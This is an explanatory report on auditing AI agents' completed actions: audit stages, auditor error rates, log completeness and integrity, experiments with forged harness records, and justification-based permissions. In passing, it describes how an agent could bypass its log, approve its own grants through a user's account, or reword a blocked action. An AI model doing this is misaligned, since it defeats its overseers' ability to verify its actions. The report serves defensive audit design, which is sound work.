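# Auditing what AI agents have done: checking recorded actions against policy and law

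## What it means to audit agents after they have acted

In a retrospective audit, an auditor uses records of AI agents' completed actions to decide whether the agents followed stated rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents built on language models now delete files, send messages and issue payments, so their failures are no longer limited to bad text. Organisations have therefore begun to need such audits.

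In early October, a retailer might ask whether every refund its AI customer-service agents paid in September complied with the refund policy. That question is not specific enough to answer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists four things that someone must specify before such a claim can be audited: the policy and its version, the actions and the period, the records and who writes them, and the rule that turns records into a verdict.

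Nian and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Auditing means reconstructing a system's behaviour and checking it against policy. Auditability means the system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to work. Accountability is the goal, and it means someone can determine whether the system complied and who was responsible if it did not. A firm can therefore pay for an audit and learn very little from it if the system is not auditable.

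### Agents, institutions and norms

In this report, an agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions. It calls a software tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results during one task. In a multi-agent system, several agents, human or artificial, pursue their goals in a shared environment. An auditor agent is a program, often built on a language model, that reviews the recorded actions of other agents.

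The vocabulary for rules comes from the study of normative multi-agent systems, a research field older than language models. A norm is a rule that says what an agent must, may or must not do, and under which conditions. The field has overlapping definitions of "institution". *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, a 2019 paper on learning normative behaviour, defines an institution as a tuple $\langle Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms \rangle$, where each norm connects a role to an action and to an artifact or another role. In a shop, the norm "a buyer pays for goods" connects the role of buyer to the act of paying and to the goods. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the agents or frameworks that monitor norms and impose sanctions. The retailer is an institution in both senses. An audit needs both because the auditor judges actions against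 roles and rules, and a finding changes nothing unless it has consequences.

### Preventing a breach or answering it

A designer can make a forbidden action impossible, or leave it possible and respond when it happens. In the Dagstuhl chapter *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) credit Jones and Sergot with first drawing this distinction for multi-agent systems. Agents cannot violate a constraint under *regimentation*, but they can under *regulation*, which other writers call enforcement, where the system is designed to influence their choice. In the chapter's example, a bank's software can guarantee that an account never goes overdrawn, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

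Electronic institutions were the most developed attempt at regimentation. Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005), in *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, describe them as fixing "the rules of the game" for societies of agents. Noriega (2007), in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, explains the idea through the fish auction at Blanes in Catalonia, where an auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer says "mine", and that one word commits the buyer to pay for the box. In the electronic version every action is a message of the form

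$$\lambda(\textit{speaker}, \textit{hearer}; \varphi; t)$$

where $\lambda$ is the type of speech act (a request or a promise, say), $\varphi$ its content and $t$ the time. Agents enter in roles, and each role may send only certain messages at certain points of a "scene" such as the bidding. Obligations are if-then rules over messages: if a buyer has said "mine" in the bidding scene, the buyer must pay in the settlement scene. A software component called a governor, attached to each agent and controlled by the institution, lets through only legitimate messages.

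Under this arrangement, no agent could break a convention, and only messages inside the institution had any effect, so a log of those messages would contain every action that counted. An agent with a mailbox, a payment account and web access is not confined in this way. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 governance framework, nevertheless builds on this tradition, including ISLANDER, the tool for specifying an electronic institution, and AMELI, the platform for running one.

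Even the builders of systems that use regimentation, meaning hard constraints that make violations impossible, wanted more flexible enforcement. Noriega pointed to public procurement, where officials cannot avoid some discretion, and to medical protocols, which have to leave physicians room for atypical cases. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, gives the example of an agent that needs to exceed the speed limit in an emergency. It also notes that regimentation presupposes that someone can implement the hard constraint. Slavkovik and colleagues object on political grounds that digital environments make it tempting to turn every norm into a constraint, and that people who can no longer break a rule may lose basic rights and a way to show that the rule is bad.

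These are good reasons to leave some rules breakable, but breaches can still be hard to find. As Noriega and colleagues observe, prohibitions are harder to monitor than obligations. An agent that owed a payment has an interest in showing that it paid, but agents don't volunteer evidence of forbidden acts, so monitoring for those acts has to be pervasive. *Monitoring norms* (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018), a survey across several disciplines, calls a monitor *partial* if two different traces of a system can look the same to it. If only one of those traces contains a breach, analysing the monitor's observations cannot show whether the breach occurred.

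Noriega and colleagues argue that an auditor can verify an agent's compliance with social norms from its communications alone, without inspecting its design. This is useful when the agent contains a language model whose internal workings nobody can interpret. The approach assumes that the messages reach the auditor unaltered.

An institution can monitor its agents while they are running or afterwards, and a retrospective audit is done afterwards. Real-time control checks an action before it takes effect and can block it, change it or send it for approval. The retailer could use both retrospective audits and real-time control.

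### The stages of an audit

Suppose that version 3 of the retailer's policy capped refunds at €200 and required customers to ask within 30 days of delivery, and that version 4 lowered the cap to €100 on 15 September. One agent reads complaints and passes the ones it accepts to a second agent, which pays through an outside payment service. (The retailer and its figures are invented.)

**Capturing the record** happens in September, while the agents are still working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans. Where several agents work together, it makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates them) responsible for keeping the record coherent.

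To **select the actions in scope**, the auditor needs a list of September's refunds, and the source of that list matters. If the agents' logs show 1,236 refunds but the payment service's statement shows 1,240, an audit of the logged refunds cannot support a claim about *every* refund, even if all 1,236 pass. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* borrows a distinction from ISA 315, a standard for financial auditors, between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event was recorded). The four refunds missing from the logs are a failure of completeness, while a logged refund that the payment service never carried out would be a failure of occurrence.

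**The auditor should apply the rule in force at the time.** A €150 refund was within the cap on 12 September but over it on 20 September, because the cap had been lowered in between. If the first agent accepted a complaint on the 14th, before the change, and the second agent paid the refund on the 16th, after it, the policy has to say which date counts. If it doesn't, the auditor should report the gap instead of quietly choosing a date.

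A check that takes a recorded action and a rule and returns a verdict can be called a normative filter, though this is not an established term. The verdict is "complies", "violates" or, when the record lacks a fact the rule depends on, "undecidable". For example, a refund with no delivery date on file is undecidable under the 30-day rule.

**Attributing responsibility.** The payments agent paid the €150 on the 20th, possibly because the complaints agent passed on the old cap, which a member of staff had forgotten to update. Nian and colleagues treat responsibility as a chain that can run from user to agent to skill (an add-on capability) to tool to outside service, possibly with a human approval in between. A log that shows only the last executor breaks this chain. Noriega and colleagues note that an agent that commits a violation is not necessarily to blame for it. In settings such as commerce,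 they regard agents as representatives of principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf they act, and the regulations bind the principals rather than the agents. So tracing the payment to the payments agent may help the retailer find which component to repair, but the retailer is still responsible for the payment.

The report should give the claim, the policy version, the period, the records used and the number of refunds under each verdict, including those that were undecidable. It is narrower than a professional auditor's opinion. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explicitly leaves out materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), sampling and the auditor's independence.

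**The finding should be open to challenge.** The complaints team might answer that the €150 went to a customer whose new kettle had caught fire. Slavkovik and colleagues have a design for handling such answers, in which every observed event becomes a case record with its evidence, an account of what happened and, optionally, an argument from the actor. One set of rules, the normative system, determines whether there was a breach, and a separate enforcement policy determines whether a justification is good enough to waive the sanction. A refund with an accepted justification is recorded as "breached, waived", not "compliant", so anyone who later wants to revise the cap can still see the breach. If new evidence changes the classification, that change is recorded too. But the design assumes an institution that makes no mistakes. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that agents have a right to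 contest decisions but leave the procedure to future work, which makes this the least developed of the stages.

### What the filters test

Rules differ in what an auditor has to look at, and how much a program can settle without help differs with them.

| The filter tests | A question about the refunds | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Was this agent allowed to pay this amount? | The agent's role, the amount, the policy version |
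| Required steps and their order | Did the agent confirm the return of the goods before it paid? | Time-stamped events |
| Purpose | Was the payment really a refund, or a gift with that label? | The label, and a judgement about whether it fits |
| Outcomes across many actions | Did customers in one region get refused far more often? | All decisions, refusals included, and a basis for comparison |
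| Open-ended legal standards | Did the customer get an answer within a reasonable time? | The facts, and a judgement about what is reasonable |

Rules about what an agent may do, and in what order, are best suited to mechanical checking. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring an agent that has accessed a certain class of data to sanitise it before making any external network call. A program can detect a violation of this rule from a sufficiently detailed log.

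Purpose is harder to check. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) designed a method for after-the-fact audits against HIPAA, the United States law on the privacy of health information. They divided the conditions in its rules into objective ones, which a program can decide, and subjective ones, which need a person. Whether a hospital sent a message and whether the patient had consented beforehand are objective. Whether the message's stated purpose is a form of treatment is subjective, even when the sender has attached a machine-readable purpose label. One rule can contain both kinds. For example, a records department must answer a patient's request at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. A program can check the 30-day limit, but a person has to decide what was feasible. Garg, Jia and Datta estimated that, of the 84 HIPAA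 clauses on transmitting information, a program could decide every condition in 17 and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24.

That estimate predates today's language models. A model will readily answer whether something was "feasible" or "reasonable", but the auditor has to treat its answer as a judgement that can be wrong.

An outcome filter that checks decisions one at a time can miss discrimination. It will pass every refusal that follows the policy, even if the pattern of refusals breaks a rule against discrimination.

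Any of these filters can apply an organisation's internal policy or the law, and the two can conflict. Dastani and colleagues characterise legal norms as those that a legislative body issues and an executive body enforces. Contracts and licences fall in between, since a company can write and monitor them but a court can enforce them. If consumer law gives the buyer of a faulty appliance more than 30 days to claim a refund, an agent that refuses such a claim on day 31 has followed the retailer's policy but broken the law. The €150 for the burnt kettle could be the reverse, a payment that breached version 4 of the policy but that the law required. A finding of "complies" is therefore ambiguous unless the report identifies the rule.

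### False positives, false negatives and AUC

Auditors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a compliant action or run that the auditor marks as a violation, and a false negative is a violation that the auditor misses. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 runs contain a violation, and an auditor agent flags 50 runs, 15 of them correctly. It has produced 35 false positives (3.6 per cent of the 980 compliant runs) and 5 false negatives (25 per cent of the 20 violating runs). Compliant runs so heavily outnumber violating ones that even this low false positive rate makes 70 per cent of the flags wrong, and someone has to review all 50.

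Many auditor agents return a score for how suspicious a run looks, and a person then picks the threshold above which a run gets flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more violations and raises more false alarms. To compare auditors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen violating run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting half:

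$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{violating}} > S_{\text{compliant}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{violating}} = S_{\text{compliant}})$$

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two violating runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three compliant runs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one violating and one compliant run. The violating run scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

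*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on stored trajectories. On policies that combine several facts, its method, in which a model reads a ledger of each run's actions and outcomes, reached an AUC of .777. A 31-billion-parameter model that read the full trajectories reached .713. Both are well above the .5 expected from guessing, but given one violating run and one compliant run, even the better method rates the compliant run as equally or more suspect more than a fifth of the time.

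The AUC does not depend on how rare violations are, so it is useful for comparing auditors but a poor guide to how many false alarms a firm will face. Calculating it, like calculating the two error rates, requires knowing which runs really violated the rule. An experimenter can label the runs beforehand, but the retailer has no such labels and must estimate its auditor's error rates by having people re-examine a sample of the refunds, including ones the auditor passed.

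## An email approval rule: which records a verdict needs

An auditor's error rate matters only if the records could settle the question. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses a fictional case to show when they can. In it, a firm uses an AI agent that reads one folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". No agent ran, so the case illustrates the reasoning but doesn't test whether auditors who follow it reach correct verdicts.

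### From a statement to an auditable claim

Nobody can check the firm's statement because it doesn't specify a period, a version of the approval policy or a record that would prove it. Many published claims about AI have the same problem. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers of AI models, using only what the developers had released with them, and found 21 per cent directly verifiable. Legal duties to keep logs, such as Article 12 of the EU AI Act, don't solve this because they don't specify which records settle a particular claim.

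The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. It has the four parts that make a claim auditable.

| Part | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a grant must cover each external email with an attachment. The grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person approves it before the email goes out |
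| Actions and period | Every message with an attachment that went from the agent to someone outside the firm during March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | Agent log (written by the agent), grant log (written by the authorisation server), delivery log (written by the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below |

A *grant* is a permission that a separate system, the authorisation server, issues as a signed token. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does. The mail gateway hashes every attachment it delivers, so an auditor can check that the document that left the firm was the one the person approved.

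The decision rule allows three verdicts on the claim as a whole:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email within the scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every email within the scope, and each one complied.
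- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor then has to say which record is missing.

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the firm's statement that a person approves every external email. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. If the firm passed this audit and kept advertising its original statement, it would be claiming more than the auditor had checked.

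### Five states of the evidence

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The auditor can conclude that the agent has more freedom than it needs. But the configuration contains no emails, so the March claim is undecidable.

State B adds three logs with consistent records of one email, tx-19, sent on 4 March. The authorisation server logged at 10:02:11 that a user called alvarez had approved a grant for the email's recipient and attachment. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and hash. This email complied, but the March claim remains undecidable until the auditor has matched every other delivery to a grant.

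In State C, the records contradict the March claim. On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment, tx-23, to press@example.net. The agent's chat window had registered a confirmation under alvarez's account, but the agent's log doesn't refer to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which a grant could have been issued, and it contains no grant that covers the email. So tx-23 violated P-7.

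The records show only that the chat window registered a confirmation under alvarez's account. Alvarez may well have wanted tx-23 sent, but neither these records nor a valid grant could show what alvarez intended or understood.

In State D, the agent's entry for another email, tx-31, refers to no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, a label that lets an auditor match entries across logs. A storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. The verdict on tx-31 is undecidable because the lost log may have recorded a grant. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, but the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure. If the lost hour came before tx-23 was sent, the log could also have recorded a grant for that email, and State C would no longer contradict the claim.

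In State E, the agent's log passes every signature check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth. The claim covers only emails the agent sent, so the fourth is a violation only if the agent sent it. A person may have sent it from the same account, the agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, or the log may have dropped the entry. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected, shows who sent it.

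Over the whole month, tx-23 alone contradicts the claim, whatever happened with the emails in States D and E. Without tx-23, those two emails would still leave the claim unsupported.

### Why one exception is enough

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. To see why, take two possible histories of March, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let $R(w)$ be the records that the auditor reads in history $w$. Suppose that

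$$R(w_1) = R(w_2), \quad \text{the claim is true in } w_1 \text{ and false in } w_2.$$

The auditor sees the same records in both histories, so it has to return the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$.

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which lists two emails, both with valid grants. In $w_1$ those were the only emails sent. In $w_2$ the agent also sent a third email without a grant and did not log it. The log is identical in both cases, so it cannot support the claim, however many compliant emails it lists. The auditor needs a record that would have been different in $w_2$.

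Contradicting the claim doesn't require a log of every email. Once the records establish that the agent sent tx-23 and that no grant covered it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records.

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent one. Second, the gateway and the authorisation server record accurately, and the agent cannot alter their records. Third, an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's holder, which would be false if, for example, the agent could operate alvarez's browser and approve its own grants. The first assumption matters in State C, where the gateway's record proves that tx-23 went out but only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. An operator has little to gain from logging violations that never happened, though faulty logging software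 could still record one.

### Three conditions that agents add

Financial auditors already test whether records are complete and whether the right person approved a payment. These tests are harder with AI agents because an agent often writes the only record of what it did and who approved it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* derives three conditions from this problem, each of which can prevent a claim from being supported.

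The evidence must include an independent record, outside the agent's control, of every relevant action. The gateway provides this for the firm because every external email must pass through it. The auditor should compare the two logs in both directions, which tests both completeness and occurrence. Without an independent record, the $w_2$ argument applies, because one could always add an unlogged violation to the history without changing anything the auditor reads. Even a gateway helps only if the agent cannot bypass it, for example through a webmail account.

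The approval also has to cover the details that determine what the action does, which for P-7 are the recipient and the attachment. If the server had recorded only that alvarez approved "an email", its entry would be the same whether alvarez had approved sending this document to this recipient or something else. A confirmation that only the agent records is no better, because the agent could log the same confirmation when nobody had given one.

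A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted a draft called *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* and has since replaced it with one known as AIMS, which states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". AIMS is a draft and creates no legal duty. The firm's own policy requires a grant to cover each email. The minimum audit fields in AIMS include the requested action but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum and still leave P-7 undecidable.

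Requiring a person to approve every email separately may not be safer, because people who face a stream of requests may start to approve them without reading them carefully. An auditor can check a single grant of approval for a defined batch just as well as separate approvals.

The last condition separates completeness from integrity, the assurance that nobody altered the entries after the agent wrote them. Logs often protect integrity with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

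$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, grades the protection of a log on four levels.

| Level | Type of log | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unprotected | None: someone could change an entry without detection |
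| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the later links |
| 3 | Signed | A third party can verify entries without relying on the original system |

Whoever controls a whole hash chain can change an entry and recompute the hashes from that point on. Detecting this requires another party to hold an earlier hash as a checkpoint, and in the email case nobody outside the firm does. Protection added later, such as a signature on an old log, doesn't show whether someone had already changed the log.

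None of these levels ensures that the log is complete. If the agent never logs an email, no link breaks and no signature becomes invalid, so the log in State E could pass every check and still be missing one email.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on harnesses, the software that runs an agent, calls tools for its language model and usually writes its log. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then made it write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28. They also kept a ledger outside the harness that logged the harness's traffic with the model and the processes it started. Comparing this ledger with the harness's record revealed the false records in all 28 runs.

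That test was easy because the researchers knew what to look for. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. Careful reading was much less accurate. Without the ledger, one language model recognised 49 per cent of altered records and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of unaltered ones. A majority of three human readers recognised 37 per cent and wrongly suspected 10 per cent.

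Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. As a result, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of the model's 28 runs in the harder test. The missing calls were never carried out, but an auditor might need to know about attempts too.

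An outside ledger can also contain false results. Dai and colleagues had a harness put a false test result in its own record and show the same result to the model, so the ledger's copy of the messages between harness and model contained it too. The false result could be detected only from the separate process log, which included the test's exit code. All the experiments used coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. An agent that sends email or pays refunds would need a second record suited to those actions.

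### Five dimensions of auditability

The email case involves more than one kind of missing evidence. Nian and colleagues sort the possibilities by asking what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on a single action. They write the verdict as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ whether it complied, $r$ who or what was responsible, and $\sigma$ the protection on the record. Each part corresponds to one dimension of auditability.

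| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the firm's records could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the agent sent an email but omits the recipient |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a policy check blocked the first version and the agent reworded it |
| Policy checkability | Can the record decide whether the action complied? | The log has no field for the grant |
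| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log shows which agent sent the email but not which agent told it to |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Someone could have edited the entry without detection |

A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. It can also do both within a single dimension, so Nian and colleagues measure both whether evidence exists and whether it is good enough to use. For example, a log that names every tool the agent called but omits the inputs and results has 100 per cent coverage of actions and close to zero fidelity. They do not prove that five dimensions are enough for every kind of agent, and they do not say how high a system should score before an organisation relies on it.

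Nian and colleagues' main formal result concerns policy checkability. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that a rule $\pi$ requires. If even one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry, the verdict on $\pi$ is undecidable. They say this is not a deep result, but it has practical consequences.

Suppose the firm has 20 rules for its agent, and 6 of them depend on the recipient's address, which the agent's log never stored. The share of rules that the log can decide is

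$$\frac{20 - 6}{20} = 0.70$$

Logging ten times as many emails in the same format would leave the share of decidable rules at 0.70. Adding the address to the log in April would make all 20 rules decidable from then on, but the share for March would stay at 0.70 unless another record contained the addresses. The gateway's delivery log does contain them, so the auditor could recover the address for any email they can match across the two logs.

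Applying the result literally can give the wrong verdict when one rule contains several requirements. Version 3 of the retailer's policy caps refunds at €200 and sets a 30-day deadline, so a €300 refund breaks it whether or not anyone recorded the delivery date. Someone who treated the policy as a single rule would call the refund undecidable if that date was missing. Writing the cap and the deadline as separate rules avoids this.

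All of this applies only to *structural* rules, which a program can check by looking up fields. Nian and colleagues contrast these with a rule that the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer. Like the subjective conditions in HIPAA, this rule requires judgement, however complete the log is. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also offers no way to check such rules about meaning.

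### What public agent code shows

Nian and colleagues used a scan of six well-known open-source projects to find out how far existing systems are from being auditable. The projects were OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The scan produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64 per cent of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

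The scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reads code and configuration files without running them. Among other checks, it traces whether outside input can reach a dangerous operation, such as one that executes text as code, without passing through a safeguard. On a benchmark built by its developers, it found 40 of the 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms.

It can do much worse on real software. Nian and colleagues also ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and got 680 findings. Automatic sorting classed 615 of them, or 90.4 per cent, as likely false positives, mostly because the assistant is designed to trust its extensions. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but it is a good reason not to assume that all 617 findings there are defects.

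Another limitation is that the scan measured security, while Nian and colleagues want to know about auditability. They acknowledge this, but argue that a system with unchecked tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions. However, a project with an unsafe tool could still keep a complete log in a place the tool cannot reach, and a project with no security findings might log nothing. The scan therefore gives only weak evidence about auditability.

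Dai and colleagues asked whether sixteen agent frameworks, including SWE-agent, kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did, though three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A language model reached these verdicts by reading the source code and citing lines. A model from another developer also found that none qualified, but it gave one framework partial credit. No person re-checked these particular verdicts.

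### Recovering responsibility when the logs are missing

Sometimes the log no longer exists or was never attached to the text. For instance, someone may have pasted the output of several agents into a report without recording which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to recover the authorship from the text alone.

Their method requires preparation. Each agent gets a secret key. As the agent writes, the method slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word) in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding text. An auditor who holds all the keys can later score how well each stretch of text fits each agent's pattern:

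$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

Here $x_j(a)$ measures how well token $j$ fits the pattern of agent $a$, and $w$ is the length of the stretch, 64 tokens in the main experiments. The scores of agents that did not write the stretch average near zero, while the true author's score stays positive. The auditor looks for points where the gap between the best-scoring and second-best agents shifts, marks these as boundaries, and assigns each segment to the agent that fits it best.

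In tests with four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that divided up the text by reading it got less than 33 per cent right. The method also recovered quite accurately the order in which agents followed one another in the final text. That order doesn't necessarily show who communicated with whom, because agents may have exchanged messages that left no trace in the text. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders made little difference.

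Knowing who wrote a passage is not enough to determine who caused a failure. Nian, Cao and colleagues studied the second question using Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent tasks in which annotators have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. They removed the agents' names from the transcripts and asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find the agent at fault. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it chose correctly.

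| How the model searched the transcript | Names present, with tracing | Names removed, no tracing | Names removed, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.16 | 4.17 | 24.45 |
| Step by step | 33.13 | 0.00 | 21.51 |
| Binary search | 42.71 | 0.00 | 21.98 |

The scores without tracing are close to zero largely because the transcript has no names for the model to choose from, so it is more informative to compare the last column with the first. Tracing recovered between 45 and 65 per cent of the accuracy the model had with the names present, but the model still named the wrong agent in more than three quarters of cases. It did worse at finding the decisive step, where its best result with the names removed was 14.71 per cent. Some of these errors are due to the model itself, which was often wrong even with a full transcript.

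An organisation that has lost its logs can use this method only if it gave its agents keys beforehand and the agents used them honestly. Rewriting the text weakens the signal. Translating it into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test what happens when someone deliberately removes or forges the signal. The scanner, the tracing method and the auditability framework come from overlapping teams, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet done a complete audit of any deployed system.

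Tracing might show that the firm's document agent wrote the text of a disputed email. It could not show whether a grant had existed, so the verdict under P-7 would stay undecidable. It also would not establish whether the firm, a software supplier or alvarez is legally responsible for the email. *Auditable Agents* and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* can both help establish facts relevant to that question, but neither offers a way to answer it.

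## Data sharing between organisations: rules a program can check

The email policy P-7 belonged to one firm, which could show an auditor all of it. When several organisations share data, each has its own rules, and some of those rules are themselves confidential. If a hospital announces that nobody may process a certain cancer record without Pam's consent, it reveals that Pam has cancer. The hospital therefore cannot simply send its full policy to its partners, and no single agent or auditor knows every rule that might apply.

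*JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) requires an agent to attach a justification to each action it takes. Anyone who can read the justification can later check whether the action was allowed, without knowing the other rules in the system.

### What a justification has to contain

Agents in JustAct exchange messages. Each message has an author and contains rules or facts in a formal language. A *statement* is a message that its author has issued, such as a hospital's permission to read a dataset. An *agreement* is a message that the organisations have jointly adopted. It sets conditions for every action that relies on it, mostly as rules of the form "error if ...". An action names the agent taking it, the agreement it relies on (its *basis*) and the statements that support it. The action's *payload* consists of the basis, the statements and the actor's identity, which the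 system adds.

An action is permitted if it meets three criteria:

- **Valid:** the rules and facts in the payload, taken together, do not lead to an error.
- **Sourced:** the authors really issued every message in the payload.
- **Based:** the payload contains the action's basis, and that agreement is in force.

Formally, let $M(a)$ be the payload of action $a$, let $b(a)$ be its basis, and let $c$ be the state of the system when the agent acts, including the statements issued so far and the agreements in force. Then

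$$\begin{aligned}
\text{valid}(a) &\iff M(a) \nvdash \text{error} \\
\text{sourced}(c,a) &\iff \text{every } m \in M(a) \text{ is a statement in } c \\
\text{based}(c,a) &\iff b(a) \in M(a) \text{ and } b(a) \text{ is an agreement in } c \\
\text{permitted}(c,a) &\iff \text{valid}(a) \land \text{sourced}(c,a) \land \text{based}(c,a)
\end{aligned}$$

where $M(a) \nvdash \text{error}$ means that no error follows from the payload.

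An auditor who has the payload and knows $c$ can always reach a yes-or-no verdict. Under JustAct, an agent that cannot produce the permission it needed counts as having acted without permission, whereas in the email case a lost grant log made the verdict undecidable.

### A patient count that passes and a read that fails

The main example recreates Brane, an existing system for processing medical data across institutions. St. Antonius, a Dutch hospital, and SURF, a Dutch research institute, took part in the project behind Brane, but the example's events are fictional.

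Amy, a data scientist, wants to know how many patients the hospital has. SURF has published a small program that counts the entries in a dataset. The hospital has issued a statement that describes its patient dataset and claims control over it. Under the agreement, called consortium 1, nobody may process a dataset, or anything derived from it, without authorisation from the organisation that controls the dataset.

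Because the records are sensitive, the hospital decides to run Amy's count itself. It issues a second statement authorising itself to read the dataset for this task, and then acts. The payload contains consortium 1, SURF's statement about its program, Amy's definition of the task and the hospital's two statements. The action passes because each message had been issued by its author, consortium 1 was in force, and no error follows from the messages. There is no error because the hospital, the only organisation that controlled any of the inputs, had authorised the read.

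Amy now wants to read the result. To justify this, she has to show that the count took place, which requires both of the hospital's statements. One of them claims control over the patient data, and that claim extends to the count because the count derives from the data. The payload contains no authorisation for Amy, so the read would be invalid, and the rules produce an error labelled as an illegal read without the controlling organisation's authorisation.

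Amy cannot get round this by writing the authorisation herself, because the system labels every rule with its author and the agreement requires one from the hospital. If she included an authorisation in the hospital's name that the hospital had never issued, the action would be valid but not sourced. If she relied on a more lenient agreement that the organisations had not adopted, the action would not be based. In the example, she waits until the hospital decides that a bare number is harmless and authorises her, and then her read passes too. The failing read is therefore hypothetical, so the prototype did not have to catch it.

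The actor chooses which statements go into the payload, so a restriction binds the actor only if the actor cannot leave it out. Another character, Dan, issues a statement claiming that he controls the patient dataset, but everyone ignores it because no action needs it. The hospital's claim works because the hospital put it in the same message as the description of the dataset. If the hospital had published the claim separately, Amy could have left it out too, and the data would have been unprotected even though the rule was correct.

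### When the organisations change the agreement

The organisations later replace consortium 1 with consortium 2. SURF regrets having published its counting program without conditions, so the new agreement gives SURF control over the program's use. The hospital finds it inconvenient to approve every use of a harmless total, so the agreement also lets it declare a derived result "insensitive", which removes the need for authorisation. The hospital then declares the patient count insensitive.

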